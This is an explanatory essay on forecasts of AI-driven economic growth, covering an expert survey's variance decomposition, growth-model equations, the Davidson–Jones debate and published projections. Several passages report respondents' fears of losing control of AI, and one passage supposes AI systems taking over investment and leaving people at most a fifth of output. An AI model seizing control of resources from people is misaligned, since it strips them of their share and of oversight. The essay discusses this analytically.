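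Some of the pooled probability of growth above 10% may come from economists who think extinction is possible. Respondents were asked to enter −100% for any quantile at which human economic activity would have ceased, and some did. A bell curve fitted to answers of −100%, 4% and 9% is so wide that it puts nearly a fifth of its probability above 10% growth, although the respondent put less than a tenth there. The pooled figures would include this error unless the researchers limited such answers before fitting the curves.

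### How the variance decomposition works

The economist Tom Cunningham compiled a table of published growth forecasts in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the growth forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts.

They imagined drawing a growth rate by picking a scenario according to its average probability, then picking a forecaster, then drawing from that forecaster's curve for that scenario. Each step can add variation to the result. Slow and moderate progress count as one scenario here because respondents gave no quantiles for them.

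Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two hypothetical forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%.

1. The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. Mean growth is 7.6% under rapid progress, where A counts four times as much as B, and 2.24% otherwise. The gap is 5.36 points.
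2. The variance between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39. Adding the variance within scenarios, 0.66, gives a total of 6.05, so 89% lies between scenarios.
3. A and B each differ from the average probability by 15 percentage points. Their disagreement about AI therefore contributes 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65, or 11% of the total.
4. Their disagreement about growth within each scenario contributes only 3%. The rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty.

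A and B disagree mainly about AI, as Cunningham would expect. The real economists' answers gave the opposite result.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
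| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

About 5% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts lies between AI scenarios. Nearly all of that 5% reflects individual economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, although a survey summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* attributes it all to disagreement about AI's abilities. That disagreement accounts for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth at a given level of AI accounts for about 50 times as much. Karger and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mostly about economics.

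The share is small because step 3 multiplies the spread in probabilities by the square of the growth gap. For 2025–2029, the economists' figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point, so disagreement about AI progress could add little to their disagreement about growth. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and half certain that it wouldn't happen, disagreement about AI would have made up roughly 8% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios about 20%.

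This also suggests how Cunningham could be right about a different group. Acemoglu's very low estimates concern the AI of the next few years, while the models that produce explosive growth assume machines that can replace nearly all labour. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides partly agree about the mechanisms but apply them to different kinds of AI. Few of the survey's respondents expected the kind of AI progress that the industry's most optimistic people do.

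### Whether the result holds up

The pooled curves treat all growth above 10% as 10%, so forecasts of 15% and 100% count the same. This matters most for the AI experts, a quarter of whom gave a median of 10% or more for 2045–2049 under rapid progress. But the cap probably doesn't reverse the result. For example, if a quarter of respondents expected 20% growth under rapid progress, the rest expected 4%, and everyone expected 2.5% otherwise, removing the cap would multiply the disagreement within the rapid scenario by seven and the squared gap between scenarios by a little over three.

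The incoherent answers are more troubling. Karger and colleagues dropped a forecaster's curves when their unconditional forecast was too narrow to be consistent with their other answers. They report dropping 11% to 21% of economists' curves, depending on the question, but their appendix gives 6% to 16%, including 7% and 16% for the two growth questions. For AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, the appendix gives 22%.

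Some of the people dropped may have been perfectly consistent. For example, an economist might give rapid progress an 8% chance, and expect growth between 5% and 25% if it happens and between 1.2% and 3.8% otherwise. The correct unconditional quantiles are then about 1.2%, 2.6% and 4.4%, since an 8% chance barely affects the 90% quantile. A bell curve fitted to these numbers is too narrow to contain the rapid scenario, so the method would drop this economist. It tends to drop the people whose growth forecasts depend most on AI's abilities, which lowers the variance between scenarios. Karger and colleagues note that poorly fitting curves could explain some of the incoherence, but do not estimate how much.

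Merging slow and moderate progress has a similar effect, because the decomposition then counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. Economists disagreed more about the chance of slow progress than about the chance of rapid progress, and the middle half of their answers for slow progress ran from 17% to 60%. But they expected only about 0.6 points more growth in 2025–2029 under moderate progress than under slow progress, so separating the two would move about one of the 16 percentage points.

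Respondents may also have imagined different things under the same label, such as AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress or AI far beyond that. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations departed from the scenarios in a fairly consistent way, usually by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The problem is harder to dismiss for the 2040s, because the scenarios don't describe AI after 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case. Another expected AI's abilities to plateau and doubted that systems based on language models could ever reach that level. They disagree about AI, but the decomposition for 2045–2049 counts their disagreement as economic. Such disagreement could account for much of the 19.4%.

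A simpler comparison avoids the fitted curves, the cap and the dropped answers. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6% for 2025–2029, compared with 2.2% for the rest. Under rapid progress, their forecast was slightly lower, at 3.3% compared with 3.5%. Economists who expected better AI therefore tended to expect more growth overall, but the difference between the two groups was small compared with the spread within each.

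In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that surveys experts every month, asked 231 experts a shorter version of the main survey's questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but growth forecasts under rapid progress were similar to the main survey's, at 3.0% for 2025–2029 and 4.0% for 2045–2049. Computer scientists, whom the main survey did not sample as a group, expected 5.0% and 5.5%. The panel has different members and answered later on average, so the higher probability could reflect either who took part or recent progress in AI.

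Together these checks support Karger and colleagues on the 2020s. Economists in both samples expected only modest extra growth by 2030 even from very capable AI, so disagreement about its abilities could not have affected their forecasts much. The dispute about the 2040s remains open, because the survey didn't ask what AI would be able to do by then.

### Which futures respondents had in mind

Respondents were told that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep AI from doing work it was capable of. The 3.5% growth forecast under rapid progress therefore includes their guesses about adoption, which were often low. In the rapid scenario, economists expected people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and in 62% by 2050.

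The written explanations also give reasons to expect delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, reports that economists compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electric power, but expected AI to spread faster. Others stressed that power stations, chip factories and robots take years to build. Under rapid progress, economists expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity in 2030 and 15% in 2050, up from about 1% in 2024.

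Delay can explain a low growth forecast for 2030 better than one for 2045–2049, when AI would have had 15 years to spread. Some respondents thought the boom would be over by then. One economist wrote that AI would raise growth mostly while firms were adopting it, so if they finished by 2045, growth would be much lower over the next five years. A forecast of 3.5% growth for 2045–2049 could therefore come from an economist who expects a large increase in output before then, or from one who expects persistent regulation and bottlenecks to prevent that increase.

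Another economist thought that GDP would miss some of the benefits, because many uses of chatbots are free and cheaper medical diagnosis could reduce measured output. Several feared that rapid progress would put people out of work faster than society could adapt. One gave a 10th percentile forecast of −2% for this reason, expecting consumer spending to collapse if the gains went to a few owners. A superforecaster thought that mass layoffs and the environmental costs of data centres would eventually outweigh the productivity gains.

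A few explanations describe misaligned AI directly. One economist feared that, under rapid progress, people could lose control of AI systems and that this could destroy most of civilisation. Another put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, entered −100% as the 10th percentile, and gave 20% annual growth as the best case. A superforecaster who also entered −100% thought AGI was more likely than not by 2050 and put the chance of human extinction at 40% if it arrived.

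Unlike the Metaculus series on the five years after AGI, the survey thus allowed for extinction. But the published medians reveal almost nothing about how likely the economists think it is. The median of their 10% quantiles for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress is 1.0%, and it would stay the same if a third of them changed their answer from zero to −100%. An economist who puts the risk of extinction at 5% can't express it, because 5% is below the lowest quantile on the form.

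Fear of catastrophe probably did not cause most of the low forecasts. In their explanations, people with low unconditional forecasts mentioned extreme outcomes less often than people with high ones, and wrote more about trade wars, politics and weak demand. Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the chart of past growth shown beside each question kept some forecasts close to the historical range.

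Forecasters who expected fast growth generally expected AI to replace workers, while the others mostly expected people to still have jobs. Among economists who expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–2029 under rapid progress, the median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 was 47%, compared with 58% among the other economists. Among superforecasters, the corresponding medians were 30% and 59%, though only ten superforecasters were in the fast-growth group.

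The survey doesn't allow the same comparison for alignment. Its scenarios require AI to do its tasks as reliably as a professional, but a misaligned system could meet that standard for years. The researchers separately asked how likely it was that leading AI systems in 2030 would carry out requests correctly, avoid obvious harm and need little oversight, but they did not ask for growth forecasts that assumed either outcome. The 3.5% therefore averages over futures in which people do and don't control very capable AI.

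## Growth models: when automation speeds growth up and what holds it back

Growth models calculate growth rates from assumptions about what machines can do. Economists can put different numbers into nearly the same equations and get either 2% growth for decades or output that becomes infinite before 2060. Working through the equations shows which numbers matter most.

### Why investment alone can't sustain growth

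A common starting point is the production function

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is annual output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, roughly a third in the United States. If capital doubles while labour and technology stay the same, output rises only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Each worker has twice as much equipment but can't make full use of it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

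Capital grows when people invest more than enough to replace what wears out. If they invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of capital = s × (Y/K) − δ

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) start with an investment rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and capital worth 2.5 years of output. The ratio of output to capital (Y/K) is then 0.4, and capital grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year.

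If labour and technology stay fixed, this growth fades. Output grows only a third as fast as capital, so Y/K falls. Once it reaches 0.25, all investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment and growth stops. By then capital has doubled, but output is only 26% above its starting level. Lasting growth in this model requires more workers or better technology.

### When machines can do every job

Suppose now that a machine can do everything an average worker does, and that it costs p times what a worker produces in a year. Owners get the most output by putting a third of their capital into ordinary equipment and two-thirds into machine workers. Once there are so many machine workers that human labour hardly counts, the production function becomes

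Y = A × (K/3)^(1/3) × (2K/3p)^(2/3)

The exponents on K add up to one, so doubling capital doubles output. Y/K no longer falls as capital accumulates, and growth stays at s × (Y/K) − δ for as long as people keep investing. With the starting values above, Y/K is 0.39 divided by p^(2/3).

| Price of a machine worker, in years of a worker's output | Y/K | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
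| 1/3 | 0.81 | 11% |
| 1/10 | 1.81 | 31% |

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. If a machine worker costs a year's output, the economy grows 2.8% a year, slightly slower than the world economy now. At a tenth of that price, it grows 31%. If all capital wore out at 20% a year, as computers might, the 31% in the last row would fall to 16%.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth and shrink labour's share of income. This holds even for the expensive machines in the table's first row if technology keeps improving. If Y/K rises 4% a year, output grows about 7% a year at first and more than 30% a year after about 35 years, because every improvement in the machines raises the growth rate.

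### When automated research accelerates

Trammell and Korinek were less confident about automating research. They concluded that it would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone, because new ideas tend to get harder to find. Ord explains the equation that several recent models use for this, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It can be written as

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

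R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive because each discovery leaves fewer easy ones. If research effort stays fixed, technology grows more and more slowly.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently their software uses computers. Doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research, so R becomes C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. The growth rate becomes c × C^λ × A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times A doubles when total research effort doubles.

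If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the growth rate rises 15% each time A doubles. If β is 3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the US economy, the growth rate falls by three-quarters with each doubling. With returns that low, growth from automated research would quickly slow unless something else kept increasing the research effort.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) identify two feedback loops. Research in one field can help another, as when better chips let AI researchers run more experiments. Better technology also raises output, and people can spend part of the extra output on more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

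Together, the loops can make each round of improvement larger than the last, even if none could do so alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips leads to a further 0.7% improvement in the same field and a 0.4% improvement in the other. If only the software loop operated, an initial 1% gain would lead to further gains of 0.7%, 0.49% and so on, for a total of about 3.3% including the initial gain. With both loops, a 1% gain in each field leads to a gain of 1.1% in each, then 1.21%, and so on.

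In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means output or technology becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The date is better read as a point by which some limit missing from the model must have taken effect.

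Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. The two loops with higher odds need laboratories and factories, which take longer to build than software takes to write.

The research equation may also overestimate progress when the number of AI researchers becomes enormous. With λ fixed, doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because a problem has only so many parts that researchers can usefully work on at once. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues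 that this limit could delay it.

### How one scarce task can limit output

So far we have assumed that machines can do every job. If they can do only some, the effect on growth depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one task falls 1% relative to another, firms use σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the cheaper task takes a shrinking share of spending as its price falls.

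Take an economy with two tasks, thinking and physical work, where thinking accounts for a third of costs. Its output relative to today is

Y = [⅓ × T^ρ + ⅔ × P^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

T and P are the amounts of thinking and physical work, and both are 1 today. Suppose AI makes thinking, which is a third of the economy, 1,000 times cheaper, so that the same spending buys 1,000 times as much of it. If σ is 0.3, then ρ is −2.33, and 1,000^(−2.33) is about one ten-millionth. The first term almost disappears, and output rises by only 19%, from 1 to (⅔)^(−0.43), or 1.19.

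| σ | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if freed people and machines do physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.18 |
| 0.67 | 2.18 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Making thinking free instead of 1,000 times cheaper would add almost nothing when σ is 0.3. In Jones and Tonetti's general formula, unlimited output of tasks that make up a share z of costs multiplies total output by (1/(1 − z))^(σ/(1−σ)), if nothing else changes. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 1% if σ is 0.3 and 2% if it is 0.5. Automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, gives the 19% above when σ is 0.3, though they print 18%.

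These small gains depend heavily on the assumption that everyone stays in their current job, as the table's last column shows. If AI did all the cognitive work, accountants and programmers could move into building, nursing or repairs. If they were as productive there as existing workers, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78%. Many would be less productive, at least for some years, so a realistic figure lies between 19% and 78%. Jones and Tonetti present the smaller number as a preliminary exercise, and their full simulations let workers change jobs.

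History gives some support to a low σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person kept growing about 2% a year. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, makes the same argument about farming, which fell from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent as it became far more productive. He calls this the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward the things an economy hasn't learned to produce cheaply.

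None of these examples shows what happens when machines learn to do nearly everything. According to Jones and Tonetti, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, presented two possibilities. Bottlenecks might limit AI's effects on growth, but growth could be explosive if AI fully automated the production of goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the paper as concluding that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded, although a singularity is possible in principle.

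### How quickly weak links could disappear

Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. They tried to estimate how quickly machines had taken over weak links in the past, then projected the process forward.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines had done in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined this with official data on output, wages and capital, setting σ at 0.3. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, because machines would have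 kept improving at the same third of tasks while people's slower improvement at the rest limited output.

Jones and Tonetti themselves call the ChatGPT estimates "heroic", and the results depend heavily on them. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To project future growth, they added a research equation like the one above. Better ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy can pay for more research. If machines improve at the pace of private business as a whole, US growth per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

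In a simulation where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Charles Jones (2026) showed a newer run in a talk about a month later, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which growth reached 13% by 2040.

The two cases differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Jones and Tonetti's measure of increasing returns is

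Φ = (λ/β) × [θ_L + θ_K × k/(1 − k)]

Here k is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. The exponents θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines, respectively, get better at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows 1%. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, which is higher when the population grows faster.

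The return to research, λ/β, is only a third for both private business and computers. But capital multiplies its effect, because better machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. With θ_L at 0.5, Φ is about 0.95 for private business, where θ_K is 4.13, and about 2.06 for computers, where θ_K is 9.96.

Even the slower case eventually leads to 19% growth a year if the population grows 1% a year. A Φ just below 1 allows very fast growth, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that nobody alive today would see it. Weak links delay the fast case too, because the remaining human tasks take about 40 years to become unimportant enough for output to explode.

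Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes more of it to timing. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest case, on the view that AI will automate work sooner than Jones considers. The computer industry's pace was fast by past standards, but people had to program its machines for each new task. An AI that could learn a job from manuals and videos might spread through the remaining tasks much faster, and no estimate from 1950–2023 would capture that.

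An explosion can happen while people still do some tasks, as long as their share of tasks shrinks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows this for AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and computers. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output is at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the researchers could produce alone, where h is the share of research tasks that only people can do. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, that ceiling is about 370 times the researchers' own output when h is 10% and about 2,200 times when h is 5%, partly because people can concentrate on the few tasks left to them.

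For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to raise this ceiling quickly and become efficient enough to supply the labour needed to reach it. Tadepalli expresses both as returns to research, which must exceed 1. From recent data, he estimates returns of 3.45 for the ceiling (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% for the slowest fifth of the efficiency improvement rates he considered and 85% for the fastest fifth. The model doesn't include the computing power that developers need for training and experiments, which could hold progress back even when AI labour is plentiful.

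### Whether 30% growth is plausible

In 2021 Tom Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* for Open Philanthropy, which asked economists to review it. He argued that AI could greatly speed up growth by replacing labour with something people can accumulate, as in the machine-worker example. Like Ajeya Cotra, he also argued that growth of 30% a year would have some precedent, because growth had already risen tenfold, by his figures from 0.3% to 3% a year.

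In his review, Benjamin Jones called 30% growth very unlikely. He objected that the tenfold figure depends on which ancient growth rate one starts from. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. He argued that history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have wrongly dismissed 3% growth with the same argument. But he agreed that the objection made him less inclined to rely on the historical multiple, which at most shows that 30% growth isn't absurd.

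Benjamin Jones also argued that growth of 30% a year would require a great deal of physical change. Income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, which he rounded to 1,000, and people would have to invent and build replacements for much of what they own, several times over. He expected resistance too, for example from airlines and pilots if something made aircraft obsolete. Davidson answered that much growth could come from giving more people what the rich already have. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people consumed over $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, enough for 18 years of 30% growth. But most poor countries haven't adopted technologies that already exist, and Jones saw no account of how AI would fix the corruption, conflict and weak property rights behind this. Davidson thought part of the explanation was a shortage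 of skills, which AI could supply.

Jones also questioned the machine-worker example's assumption that twice as many machines produce twice as much. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but doubling their number doesn't get anyone across town faster and might cause traffic jams. Faster trips depend on somebody inventing a faster way to travel. AI might do that too, but research also needs experiments, and an AI that needed a bigger particle collider would have to wait years for it. If he is right, Y/K would fall as people added machines, and growth would slow even after full automation unless new inventions kept raising Y/K.

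Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much bottlenecks would limit growth. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple income. Spread over a decade, these results amount to extra growth of 4% and 15% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, they correspond to a σ of about 0.37 and 0.67. If freed workers could also move to the remaining tasks, income would triple with Jones's σ and increase eightfold with Davidson's, or 12% and 23% a year over a decade. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. This is somewhat closer to Jones's figure, but it comes from an economy in which machines could not yet do most cognitive work.

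Jones and Davidson's views were closer by the end of the exchange. Jones found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade, and Davidson agreed that such growth became less plausible the longer it lasted.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider explosive growth by 2100 about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work. They found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They think bottlenecks are a relatively weak objection, because automating everything else would raise output enormously before bottlenecks stopped the growth.

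The weak-link formula supports them in some cases. Suppose people must always do tasks that make up 5% of costs, and σ is 0.3. If nobody changes jobs, unlimited output of everything else raises total output 3.6-fold, equivalent to growth of 6.6% a year for 20 years. If everyone could move into those tasks, output would rise 72-fold, equivalent to 24% a year for 20 years. The higher figure requires almost the whole workforce to become competent carers, electricians and teachers, so growth would probably fall well short of it. Still, an economy with permanent bottlenecks could have a long boom before growth slowed.

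### Delayed, bounded and sustained growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, when fast growth starts depends on how quickly machines improve, and whether it lasts depends on whether any essential task will always require a person.

| | People must always do 3% of tasks | Machines eventually do every task |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve at the pace of private business | Growth rises slowly, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises slowly and explodes after 2100 |
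| Machines improve at the pace of the computer industry | Growth rises quickly, then falls towards 0.5% | Output becomes infinite before 2060 |

The 0.5% is how fast Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their own tasks. Once machines do everything else at almost no cost, output can grow only as fast as the remaining human work improves. The elasticity σ affects how high output rises before then, but the limit remains as long as σ is below 1.

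Growth statistics would be a poor guide to whether growth will later explode or fall away. At the slower pace, Jones and Tonetti found these paths indistinguishable for 75 years. A government that saw growth rise from 2% to 2.5% could not tell which path it was on. It would learn more from tracking which tasks machines still couldn't do and whether that list was getting shorter.

The dates also assume that a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper and never returns it to a person. The model leaves out regulatory delays, strikes and policy reversals. Charles Jones says in his paper that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, and in his talk he notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the 2005 DARPA race. Slow adoption would delay growth in every cell of the table. A law that permanently reserved some essential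 work for people would also move the economy from the right-hand column to the left.

Davidson doubted that such laws could prevent explosive growth permanently. Like Christiano, he thought one permissive region would be enough, and he expected other regions to copy it or shrink in comparison. This assumes that the region could buy the energy, minerals and chips it needed, and that other countries would tolerate it. Tadepalli leaves out regulation and assumes that developers divide their researchers and computers to get as much research as possible.

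The models of Tadepalli and of Jones and Tonetti have no term for alignment and assume that machines produce what their owners want. Erdil and Besiroglu note that without explosive growth, people might solve alignment more slowly because it would seem less urgent. Charles Jones treats AI risk separately from his growth forecasts. He argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. Serious harm could therefore come while growth was still 2% or 3%.

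Growth in the model could be even higher if AI systems took control of investment. In the first row of the machine-worker table, people invest 20% of output and the economy grows 2.8% a year. If AI systems ran the same economy and put 80% of output into building more machines, it would grow 26% a year, but people would have at most a fifth of output to live on instead of four-fifths.

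## Growth projections for the next decade and the data so far

Growth models can produce almost any growth rate, depending on the assumptions about machines. Published projections for the next ten years vary nearly as much, from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of 30%. Most rest on a few assumptions that are easy to compare.

### What the published projections assume

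*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 projections made between March 2023 and September 2025. The table below shows eight of them. They come from Daron Acemoglu of MIT; the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; the bank Goldman Sachs; Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek; Korinek and Donghyun Suh; and Epoch AI, whose model is called GATE.

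| Projection | Growth a year | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | +0.07 points | Firms profitably use it for 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | +0.15 points | It affects about 10% of GDP, perhaps 15% within two decades |
| OECD (2024) | +0.25 to 0.6 points | It cuts costs by 30% on the tasks it does |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | +0.68 to 1.3 points | Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs, or a repeat of past technology booms |
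| Goldman Sachs (2023) | +1.5 points | It could do up to a quarter of current work, and most firms have adopted it |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | +2.8 points | It makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18% in total | It can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE (2025) | 30% in total by 2035 | It can do most tasks within 20 years, and the world invests as much in it as would be optimal |

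The figures aren't strictly comparable. Cunningham lists the last two as extra growth, although they are total growth rates. Acemoglu and the OECD forecast growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. Goldman Sachs forecasts growth in output per worker, which usually rises about one and a half times as much as TFP because firms invest more when they become more productive.

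Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could help with 20% of the tasks in the US economy and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then assumed that AI would cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%, or about 15% of its total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

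The result is only as reliable as its inputs. The 23% figure comes from research on computer vision, not on systems that write or program, yet Penn Wharton used it too. Aghion and Bunel chose different inputs after reading the same kind of evidence, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers, which use the same formula, and attributes the gap to these inputs. The International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's method for Europe but assumed that the gains would arrive in five years instead of ten, which by itself doubles the annual figure.

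Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and the OECD mostly estimated the effect that the AI available when they wrote would have once firms adopted it. Goldman Sachs went slightly further. Its analysts judged which office tasks AI could do, up to a fixed difficulty of four on a seven-point scale, and left out physical work. They also counted their ten years from widespread adoption, which in the past has come about 20 years after a technology's breakthrough, so their estimate of 1.5 points is not a forecast for any particular decade.

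Korinek and Suh instead assumed that AI would keep improving. They ranked tasks by how much computation they require and let machines do more of them over time until they could do them all. In their main AGI scenario this takes 20 years, growth rises about tenfold to 18%, and wages eventually fall by about 85%. If reaching that point takes only five years, growth is nearly the same, with output doubling every four years, so an earlier AGI mostly changes when the faster growth begins.

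Statements by people at AI companies are closer to the bottom of the table. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that Cunningham divides forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". It suggests that the groups disagree because they start from different beliefs, not because they see AI differently.

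The table can't settle that, because the low and high estimates mostly concern different kinds of AI. A better comparison would use one model and vary the amount of AI progress.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) presents scenarios for the US economy up to the start of 2030. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and its lead authors are Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, whose earlier models gave both explosive and very gradual growth. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and does not call them predictions.

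The model separates the share of tasks that AI can affect from the share of those tasks for which people use it. The table weights each task by the wages employers pay for it.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
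| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

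In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of work and cuts the cost of that work by 26%, close to Acemoglu's figures of 4.6% and 27%. TFP rises 0.7%, as in his estimate, but by 2030 rather than over ten years.

The extreme scenario produces so much more growth because the inputs multiply. To a first approximation, the rise in TFP is

labour's share of income × tasks affected × frequency of use × gain per use

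with the gain measured as a natural logarithm. In the modest scenario this is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7%. In the extreme scenario it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14%. No single input is more than three times as large as in the modest scenario, but together they make the gain 20 times as large.

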